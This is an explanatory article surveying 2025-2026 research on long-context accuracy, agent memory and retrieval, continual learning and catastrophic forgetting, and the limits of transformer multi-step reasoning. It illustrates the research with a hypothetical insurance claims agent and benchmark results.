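In tests, models from 2025 answered questions much less accurately when they were given more text. On *CorpusQA* (2026), whose questions cover whole collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% at 128,000 tokens and 51% at a million. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that scores fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points across 11 models as the context grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. Scores fell most on questions that combined facts from several documents, where Qwen3 Coder went from 93% to 61%. Scores can also drop suddenly near the end of the context window. In *Scalable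 and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), GLM-4.6 scored 70.9% at 128,000 tokens and 26.6% at 200,000, although it accepts both lengths.

Newer models do better, but length isn't the only source of difficulty. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, on artificial tasks of about 128,000 tokens each. The leading models did well on several of the easier versions, but scores fell steeply as the questions became harder.

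Qin and colleagues tried to measure what makes a question hard. They collected 6,550 questions on real texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and gave each question three scores:

- **Scope** is the proportion of the text that the answer depends on.
- **Dispersion** is the proportion of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.
- **Depth** is the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Looking up the years of two films and then comparing them has a depth of two, because the two look-ups don't depend on each other.

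Suppose the answer to a question about a 100,000-token file depends on two passages of 500 tokens each. If 1,000 tokens separate them, dispersion is 1,000 ÷ 99,000, or about 1%. If one passage is at the very start of the file and the other is at the very end, dispersion is 100%.

Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models. They estimated how much scores changed when one property rose from a fairly low to a fairly high value (the 25th to the 75th percentile for the same kind of task) and the others stayed fixed. Scores fell by 2.1 points for scope, 1.6 for depth, 1.1 for dispersion and 1.7 for length. Extra length lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was widely scattered and by 1.1 when it was close together. The researchers describe the fall with scattered evidence as sharp in their abstract, which overstates a two-point loss.

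The gap was wider when scope and dispersion rose together. Models scored 3.6 points above the task average on questions low in both, and 2.9 points below it on questions high in both. These are correlations, and some of the measurements are rough. For example, the two models that mapped out the reasoning steps agreed on depth for only 65.6% of the questions.

How much of its context window a model can use depends on the task. The best models can find a particular passage almost anywhere in a million tokens. The newest flagship models have fewer published results for counting and combining information, but *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes OOLONG-synth as a test on which frontier models do not yet score near the maximum. In OOLONG-synth, thousands of small classification tasks are joined into one document, and models must answer questions about the totals.

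### Notes, search and compaction

External memory can hold far more than any context window, but information has to survive several steps before the model can use it. Suppose a customer rings in January to say that she will move house in March:

| Step | What the harness does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Saves a record of the call | It records that she rang about her claim and leaves out the move |
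| Summarise | Shortens a week of calls to a paragraph | The paragraph omits the date of the move |
| Index | Files the note so that a search can find it | The note goes under "phone calls" and not under her address |
| Retrieve | Picks out the notes that best match the present question | A search for where to send her cheque returns notes about cheques |
| Insert | Copies those notes into the context window | Her old address, or a note about another customer, misleads the model |

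Many systems index notes by meaning. A separate network turns each note into a vector, giving similar vectors to notes with similar meanings. The harness then turns the question into a vector and retrieves the notes whose vectors are closest. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Retrieving more notes lowers the chance of missing the right one but brings in more irrelevant text. Mohsin and colleagues include this trade-off in their list of basic limits.

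Outdated notes can do more harm than missing ones, because an agent with no address on file may ask for one but will probably use last year's address if it finds it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces MERIT, a test for this problem. In its hard tier, a fact changes during the work, and to pass, the agent must act on the latest value, not just state it in conversation.

Agents also need memory within a single long task. When the context window fills up, many harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarizes the work so far and the summary replaces the full record. This lets the work continue, but OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details such as why an earlier repair failed. The losses compound if each new summary draws on the last one. If each summary kept 90% of the details that would matter later, about 35% would be left after ten summaries.

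OpenAI introduced an alternative with GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its programming harness. The model keeps notes across successive context windows instead of repeatedly compressing everything into one summary. It can also search its earlier windows, including messages and tool output, for details missing from its notes, but it must first detect that something is missing. In September 2026 the feature was experimental, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

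### Testing memory across conversations

LoCoMo, from 2024, was one of the first widely used tests of long-term memory. Its conversations come from pairs of language-model agents, each with an invented personality and a timeline of life events, that talked over many sessions. People then corrected inconsistencies in the conversations, as *Hippocampus* (2026) describes. The questions cover single facts, facts from different sessions, and the order of events.

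According to *AMA* (2026), LoCoMo has ten conversations of about 16,600 tokens each. Any leading model can now read a whole conversation before answering, so a high score on LoCoMo doesn't necessarily mean that the model's memory system works. *Memanto* (2026) argues more generally that, as context windows grow, results on memory benchmarks reflect the model's own reasoning more and the memory system less.

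LongMemEval moved closer to everyday use, with 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. It covers five abilities: picking out facts, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, keeping track of facts that change, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. Its standard histories are about 115,000 tokens long, which current models can also read in one go.

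Its successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), is far too long for that. Its histories contain up to 115 million tokens, drawn from records of agents working on websites, including an online shop and an office system. The 451 questions are about things an experienced colleague would know, such as where a control is, how a page changes after a click, or which assumption about the site is wrong. A memory system takes in the records one at a time. For each question, it passes up to 200,000 tokens to a fixed model, which writes the answer.

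The strongest existing RAG system averaged 48.5%. Codex, which could search the records as ordinary files, reached 69.3%, and a version that Wu and colleagues adapted for the task reached 72.5%. But Codex needed about three minutes per question, nearly seven times as long as a RAG system that Wu and colleagues built, which reached 57.8%.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well a model understands evidence when it doesn't have to find it. They gave GPT-5.4-mini only the records that contained the answer. It still got only 65% right, partly because some records were too long for its context window. When they cut the records down to the relevant screens and added notes on procedures, it got 86%. Better retrieval would therefore help, but so would better preparation of the retrieved records.

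### A note the agent can find but doesn't use

Suppose the claims agent writes a note in February that a certain roofing firm often bills storm customers for old damage. If someone asks about the firm in May, the agent finds the note and repeats it accurately. But when the firm's next invoice arrives, nobody asks about the firm, so the agent doesn't look up the note and approves the invoice. A human colleague who had handled forty claims would probably know to check the invoice without looking anything up.

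*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) similarly distinguishes access to past information from the use of new knowledge, and most memory tests measure only access. Long contexts and good notes could make weight updates unnecessary, as some people expect, only if the notes changed what an agent does even when nobody mentions them.

In LongMemEval-V2, GPT-5.4-mini was given the right records and Codex to search them. It correctly answered 99% of questions about fixed features of a website, but only 52% of questions about a site's recurring traps. In the trap questions, an inexperienced worker sends a screenshot and needs advice, so some of the difference may come from the model having to read the picture as well as remember the trap.

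MemoryArena tests more directly whether an agent can use what it remembers, through series of tasks in which later ones depend on what the agent learned from earlier ones. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models that were nearly perfect on LoCoMo scored between 40% and 60% on MemoryArena. It attributes the drop to a gap between recalling information and acting on it. That is plausible, but MemoryArena's tasks also include web navigation and formal reasoning, so an agent could remember everything it needed and still fail.

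## Can a deployed model learn from experience?

The claims agent had a note about the roofing firm's habits and still approved its invoice. For the agent to learn from experience, something about it has to change so that it handles the next invoice differently. *Continual Learning Exam* describes every change of this kind with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1},\,s_{n+1})=U_n(\theta_n,\,s_n,\,e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the model's weights, $s_n$ is everything the harness stores (notes, saved procedures, instructions), $e_n$ is the new experience, and $U_n$ is the procedure that uses that experience to update the weights, $s_n$ or both. If the weights stay fixed, only $s$ changes. Researchers traditionally used "continual learning" for changes to the weights, but the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also uses it for changes to $s$.

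Unlike a note, a lesson stored in a model's weights can affect every answer without a search. But storing it there can damage what the model already knows.

### Why new training damages old abilities

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Training changes them by gradient descent: an algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the current examples, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols,

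$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new examples, $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The old examples appear nowhere in this formula. For a small step, the error on them changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

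The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is positive, learning the new material also reduces the error on the old material. If it is negative, the error on the old material rises, and nothing in the training corrects it.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose its output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and it has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. It is then trained only on a new example, the input (1, 0), for which the correct output is 3. Because $x_2$ is 0, the second weight doesn't affect the output, so training changes only the first weight, raising it to 3. The network now outputs 3 for the new example, but 4 instead of 2 for the old one.

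Weights of 3 and −1 would have given the right answer to both examples, so the network could have fit both. It forgot the old example because training used only the new one.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989, and *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) calls it a persistent challenge for models trained on one task after another. Researchers describe the difficulty as a trade-off between stability (keeping old abilities) and plasticity (acquiring new ones). Developers can easily achieve either one alone, by freezing the model's weights to keep old abilities or by updating them in large steps to learn new data quickly.

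### Replay, penalties and extra weights

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. In the two-weight network, training on both examples together leads to the weights 3 and −1. Replay is popular and effective, but the amount of material to rehearse grows with the model's experience, as Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. That material is also hard to choose for a modern language model, which has been through several rounds of training with different aims.

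Another approach penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It minimises

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects old abilities. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information, which is large if a small change in that weight would greatly alter the probabilities the model gives to its answers. The method therefore keeps important weights close to their old values while letting unimportant ones change freely.

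In the two-weight network, both weights matter equally for the old example. If $\lambda=1$, $F_i=1$, and the error is half the squared difference from the right answer, training settles on weights of 2 and 1. The network then answers 2 to the new example instead of 3, and 3 to the old example instead of 2. A higher $\lambda$ would make the old answer better and the new one worse. The method misses the perfect solution because it penalises changes to each weight separately, even when lowering one would make up for raising the other.

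A developer can also leave the old weights alone and add new ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large table of weights and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers, while two thin tables of rank 16 hold 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. Removing the thin tables restores the old model exactly but also removes what it learned through them. While they are in place, they also affect the model's answers on old subjects. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that models trained with LoRA forget less than models trained the ordinary way, but also learn less.

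### Newer ways to change the weights

Lin and colleagues tried to confine each lesson to a small part of the model, using a method they call sparse memory finetuning. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced one layer with a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which the model reads only a few for each token. They counted how often new text used each slot, compared the counts with those for ordinary text, and updated only the slots that the new text used unusually often.

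Researchers taught the model 1,000 facts in sequence, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, for the same amount of new knowledge. Part of the advantage came from using a different training algorithm, but the sparse method also forgot less when all three used the same one. The choice of memory slots also matters, because updating every slot that the new text touched still caused catastrophic forgetting.

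Later tests support the claim about forgetting more than the claim about learning. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already finished pre-training, and reports quick learning with little forgetting. But in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the method on a model with half a billion weights and raised its score on medical exam questions by only 2.5 points. Its general abilities changed by at most about a point. LoRA and full finetuning gained more on the exam but lost more general ability.

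Other methods change what the model trains on. In Self-Adapting Language Models (2025), a model writes its own training examples from new material, and reinforcement learning rewards the examples that improve the model's results after it trains on them. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher has a worked demonstration in its context window. Training brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's, which moves the lesson from the context window into the weights.

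Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while it is in use, by training it on the text it has just received. This counts as continual learning only if the updates persist, and some versions reset the weights after each input.

Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, builds fast and slow learning into the network itself. Some layers update immediately when new information arrives, while others change slowly, which protects older knowledge. Google built a model called Hope this way, and it beat standard designs on several benchmarks, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article on the news site Transformer. Hope had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro has an estimated trillion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Google's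 tests didn't cover whether Hope could learn new skills in realistic settings.

These results come from different models and different tests, so they can't show which method is best. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model, Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. Some of the methods change the weights, and others only rewrite the model's instructions. The ranking changed with the kind of learning the test required:

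| What changes | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks, one after another | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three | A method that rewrites the prompt gained almost 40% on a finance task, then lost nearly all of it |
| Facts in Wikipedia, month by month | Reinforcement learning picked up changes without losing unchanged facts | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
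| Share prices after company reports, year by year | Self-distillation improved on later years, to about 62% | Reinforcement learning and rewritten prompts got worse on later years |
| Chains of actions in an email program | Stored advice and ordinary training both helped at every length | Success was near zero by ten steps |

The paper concludes that continual learning is not a single capability. This fits the results well, since a method that retains old answers will struggle when those answers become false. The ranking is less certain, because the experiments used one fairly small model, without a chain of thought, and modified the self-distillation method so that the teacher was the model from the previous stage. The results also show that keeping the weights fixed doesn't prevent forgetting, because a method that rewrites a prompt can overwrite an old instruction as easily as training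 can overwrite a weight.

### Agents that learn through notes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to measure how much agents with fixed weights learn from experience. It consists of sequences of related problems in six fields: software engineering, radio signals, disease forecasting, databases, poker and sales forecasting. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that the agent can discover only by working through it.

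In the database sequence, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under deliberately obscure names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. An agent that works out the naming system early can answer later questions quickly. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

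A good score on such a sequence might only mean that the model was strong to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory intact (stateful) and once with a reset before every problem (stateless). The difference between the two rewards is the gain, which they divide by the room left for improvement:

$$\hat g=\frac{\bar r^{\text{stateful}}-\bar r^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max}-\bar r^{\text{stateless}}}$$

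If an agent averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. That is roughly what the best systems achieved. The paper's headline finding is that systems which simply kept the whole history in the context window beat those with dedicated memory software. The current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, has revised scores for the same 12 systems, and these gains come from it:

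| What the agent keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 24.1% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| A notepad that the model edits | 18.2% | 15.6% | 8.1% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | Not tested | 22.4% | Not tested |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | Not tested | 7.7% | Not tested |
| The developer's own harness | 24.1% | 12.0% | Not tested |

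The headline result doesn't hold for every pairing of model and memory method. GPT-5.4 gained more with Mem0 than with the whole history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more with a notepad, although these differences could be due to chance. The paper's 95% margin of error for GPT-5.4 with its whole history was ±9.1 points.

The test also favours keeping everything, because most of its sequences contain only tens of problems, far fewer than a real office handles. The leaderboard has no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and no method that updates weights. It also has no human scores, so we don't know whether a person would gain 30% or 90%.

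Agents often settled on a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback contradicted it. The top-ranked system improved clearly at sales forecasting and radio monitoring, but barely at poker, disease studies or fixing software. A larger experiment, *SCLATE* (2026), ran ten models through 346 rounds of work and found that every kind of memory beat having none. Adding separate memory software to the harness's own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

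An instruction learned on one kind of task can also hurt an agent's work on others. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found this in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* when they gave a code-repairing agent a memory of useful instructions. They then sorted the instructions by type of task and retrieved only the matching ones. Over 27 sequences, this agent scored 0.063 higher than one with a single shared memory and 0.055 higher than one that never updated its memory, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agent with the shared memory therefore did slightly worse than the one that never updated its memory.

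Memory is hard to test with tasks that have nothing in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) build sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks in which later tasks deliberately reuse answers, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. They find that, by comparison, sequences without guaranteed overlap barely distinguish good memory designs from bad ones.

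The headline scores in *Continual Learning Exam* show how hard the work is but reveal little about learning, because they include no comparison with an agent whose memory is reset. The exam's 120 tasks, written by professionals, each have five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise failed work once after feedback. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would score about the same, passing about 46% of the levels and finishing about 24% of the tasks.

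### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wanted a game that models were unlikely to know from training. It chose Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part Epoch AI used. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each played it up to 30 times. The models had the rules, a card database and a place to keep notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of their games would count.

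Their scores stayed roughly flat across all 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives out of 21 that Epoch AI used as its expert standard. (That figure came from one experienced player's recollection of a recent game.)

The models' main tactical weakness was taking too much fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and so shortens the day, since a day in the game ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and can play about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and could play 7.7 rounds, while random play took 3.5 and allowed 5.3. The models also experimented little. They had many practice games to spare but used their favourite type of deck in at least half of them.

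Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide of an experienced player's advice, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. This suggested that models couldn't make good use of lessons even when someone else wrote them down. But on 27 July, Epoch AI replaced the guide with a more detailed one that recommended a particular deck and gave step-by-step instructions, and scores rose by more. The small gain from the first guide was therefore at least partly due to the guide itself. Following step-by-step instructions is easier than applying general advice, though, so the second result doesn't fully resolve the concern about whether models can use written lessons well.

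Scores also depended on when the harness began compaction. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when compaction began at 250,000 tokens instead of near its context limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction.

The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that GPT-6 Astra's score jumped in September, partly because the model discovered how to exploit a card that bypasses much of the game's fatigue and travel. The best human player in Epoch AI's own study had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure broad learning, not the discovery of "one weird trick". The ban is reasonable for comparing models, but most employers would count finding a legitimate shortcut as learning.

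Epoch AI now reports that frontier models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. Only 13 people completed the human comparison, and a high score doesn't show that a model learned while playing. To check for learning, Epoch AI compares a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two. In July, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one set-up, and other leading models had gained two to three.

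The title of the July report is therefore out of date for the newest models, which do learn from practice at this game. Their improvement apparently levels off early, since Epoch AI found that extending runs from 10 playthroughs to 18 had little effect. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, found that agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. It suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

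### Twelve hours on one task

A week after Epoch AI's July report, ByteDance's research group Seed published much more encouraging results. *EdgeBench* (2026) contains 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, large software projects, mathematical proofs and games. An agent can work on each task for at least 12 hours, and human experts needed an estimated 57 hours per task on average. Agents can run their own tests and submit work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or comments.

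The average score across all the tasks rose with time along an S-shaped curve:

$$S(t)=\frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the score at which the curve levels off, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half that score, and $\beta$ sets its steepness. The researchers call the curve log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, so most of the improvement came early.

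The curve fits the averages well ($R^2=0.998$, where 1 is a perfect fit), partly because of how the averages are calculated. The score at any time is the best so far, so it can never fall, and averaging 134 such curves smooths out the jumps and plateaus in each. Three other S-shaped formulas fit almost equally well. When fitted to the first 6.5 hours, the curve closely predicted the rest of the 12, so it is useful for forecasting, but it is weak evidence for any particular theory of how agents learn.

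A rising best score also doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because more attempts mean more chances to get lucky. The researchers tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. One continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point gap is good evidence that the agent used its earlier work, although the best short runs still reached 84% of the long run's score.

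EdgeBench also claims that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. This figure is based on how much each model improved in two hours on 18 tasks where the models made similar first attempts. That improvement grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

### Improving a draft and learning a job

The EdgeBench and July board-game results can both be right, because they come from different kinds of tests. An EdgeBench agent improves one piece of work. Its progress is stored in the work, the judge gives it feedback, and it can go back to the previous version if a change makes things worse. In the board game Earthborne Rangers, each playthrough starts from the beginning. The agent has to find out for itself which objectives count, work out which of its many moves helped, and write down what it learned in a form it can use in a different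 situation.

In the claims office, the first kind of learning would be redrafting a difficult report as the manager comments on each version. The second would be handling the forty-first claim better because of the previous forty. An employer can't infer how quickly the agent would learn the job from a faster rate of improvement within a two-hour task.

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested five agents on sequences of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept both its conversation and its files from earlier problems, while the other started afresh every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the versions that kept their history led by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. At the deadline their average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

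Experience saved the agents time here but seldom improved their final answers. Much of the early lead may reflect a faster start, because an agent scores zero until it submits a working solution. With its history, Kimi K3 submitted one 9.2 minutes sooner, nearly a third of the time allowed. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the first working solution was hardly better with experience than without it. Most of these comparisons come from a single pair of runs, so the figures for individual agents are uncertain.

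Qin, Deng and colleagues gave agents only written lessons from earlier problems. The lessons changed how the agents began and searched but didn't consistently improve their final results. The roofing-firm note failed in much the same way. Saving half an hour on every claim would still be valuable to an insurance company, even if the decisions were no better. It would matter less in research, where the aim is a result nobody could have reached before.

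### Why companies keep the weights fixed

According to the news site Transformer, leading chatbots in early 2026 had weights that stayed fixed after release, and what looked like memory of a user was stored text. *Continual Learning Exam* similarly reports that in October, agent products such as Claude Cowork and Codex relied on set procedures for storing memories and skills. Learning from use is not new, since recommendation systems on social media adjust continuously to their users. The obstacles are greater for a general-purpose assistant, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that continual learning may prove easier than it seems.

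Developers test the safety of a particular set of weights before release, so if those weights then change every day, the results may no longer apply. The computer scientist Yejin Choi raised this problem at Davos in January 2026. Users could also teach a model bad behaviour on purpose, and many well-meant corrections could gradually weaken its earlier training. Notes are safer in this respect because a person can read, correct or delete them.

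Updating shared weights also creates a privacy risk, because details from one insurer's claims could appear in the model's answers to a competitor. Even if the insurer's files were later deleted, it would be hard to remove their effect from billions of weights.

Separate weights for each customer would prevent such leaks but would cost more. A full copy of a large model is too big to keep for every user. A LoRA adapter is small enough, and Transformer compares its size to that of a short phone video. But each adapter still needs training, and a company with a million customers would have a million slightly different models to check.

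Developers can avoid most of these problems by collecting records of use, removing private or harmful material, training a new version and testing it before release. The company then learns from experience, but the agent in the claims office does not improve until the next version replaces it, and that version may not include lessons from that office.

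## Where does multi-step reasoning break down?

Even with the whole file on April's storm claim in its context window, the claims agent would still have to work through a series of steps to decide whether to pay, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Critics have argued for years that language models fail at this kind of work once there are enough steps. Their evidence includes test results, as well as mathematical proofs about how much a transformer can compute before it writes its next token.

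### How much one pass can compute

To produce a token, a transformer runs the text through its layers once, in order. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of work for each token, however hard the question is. A longer text adds work to each round but doesn't add rounds, because the extra work is done in parallel.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) compared the transformer with a circuit, a network of gates that each do one simple operation, such as checking whether at least half of their inputs are on. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. They proved that if a transformer stores its numbers with limited precision, as real ones do, a circuit of fixed depth can do everything the transformer does in one pass, with a number of gates that grows only as a fixed power of the text's length. Complexity theorists call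 the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

Some problems seem to need more rounds than that. One is working out where five different cups in a row end up after a list of instructions that each rearrange them. A person would follow the instructions one at a time, and nobody knows a circuit of fixed depth that works for lists of every length. Nobody knows one for solving systems of linear equations either, or for deciding whether a map of one-way streets contains a route between two places.

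But nobody has proved such a circuit impossible. The negative results rest on a conjecture, widely believed by complexity theorists, that certain classes of problems are strictly larger than TC⁰. If the conjecture is false, Merrill and Sabharwal's comparison with circuits still holds, but it no longer rules out solving the cups problem.

The results also apply only when the input is long enough, which can mean very long. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so a model can merge the instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,024 instructions to one in ten rounds. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long a list this kind of shortcut can handle. A transformer with 32 layers can solve problems like the cups for lists of up to 107 items, and one with 80 layers can handle about 440,000,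 because each doubling of the list needs only about four more layers. These figures describe what a transformer could do with the right weights, which training may not find.

### What writing the steps down adds

A chain of thought lets a model do more rounds than a single pass allows, because each token it writes becomes part of the text for the next pass. An 80-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens does up to 800,000 rounds in sequence. With the cups, it can write down the new arrangement after every instruction, which makes each step easy.

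How much this helps depends on the length of the chain, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed for slightly idealised transformers:

| Tokens written for an input of length *n* | What the model could solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* (20 for a million tokens) | Little more; one-way routes probably remain out of reach |
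| About *n* | The cups, and anything else that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states |
| About *n*² | One-way routes |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* |

The last row covers most algorithms that people would call practical. The theorems therefore limit the work a model can do per token, but put no comparable limit on what it can solve with a long chain. They don't guarantee that a trained model will write the right chain, or that the chain will be short enough to run in practice. If the chain's length grows as *n*², a 1,000-token question could need a chain of a million tokens.

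He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested whether models depend on what they write. They trained small transformers on a mathematical version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right about 1.7% of the time. Models trained to write a chain solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 instructions, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain before the answer. Models trained without a chain solved only short lists, though those with more layers could solve longer ones.

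The researchers then erased the reasoning chains of openly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and accuracy on the competition mathematics of MATH-500 and AIME fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not lower accuracy, since the model could still find the answer among them, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. These models clearly use their chains, but the drop is weaker evidence that the problems require one, because a model trained to answer directly might do better than a reasoning model without its chain.

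Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, that chains of thought are "still just next‑token prediction". That accurately describes how a model writes them, but the text can still be useful. In the cup experiment, it contained the intermediate results, and the model could not solve the problem without them.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. This is compatible with the theorems, which allow a lot of computation in one pass on inputs of ordinary length.

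### Multiplication by familiar pieces

A trained transformer may fall far short of what it could do with ideal weights. *Faith and Fate* (2023), an influential early study of this gap by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, broke problems such as long multiplication into a graph of small steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. GPT-4 did worse as the graph became deeper, according to Merrill and Sabharwal's summary of the result. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models were matching pieces of a calculation to similar pieces in their training data, without a general procedure for putting them together.

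Multiplication suits this kind of test because its difficulty is easy to control. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25, plus carrying in both cases. The digits in the middle of the answer depend on the most steps.

Later experiments fit the explanation. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that models have particular trouble with the middle digits of an answer. Models can also find the first digit more reliably than the last, which is odd if they use the method children learn at school. In 6,128 × 7,304, the last digit requires only 8 × 4 = 32, so it is 2. The first digit depends on the whole calculation, but it can be estimated from 6,000 × 7,300, which is about 44 million. A model that is good at the first digit and bad at the last is probably estimating.

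Most of this work dates from before reasoning models became common, and a model with a calculator doesn't need to multiply unaided. But the work raised the question of whether models trained to write long chains of reasoning had learned general procedures or had only got better at longer versions of familiar problems. Researchers tried to answer that question with the next generation of tests.

### Apple's puzzles

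In June 2025, researchers at Apple tried to answer it with puzzles that they could make gradually harder without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
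| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | No single formula |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into given stacks | Grows roughly in proportion to *n* |

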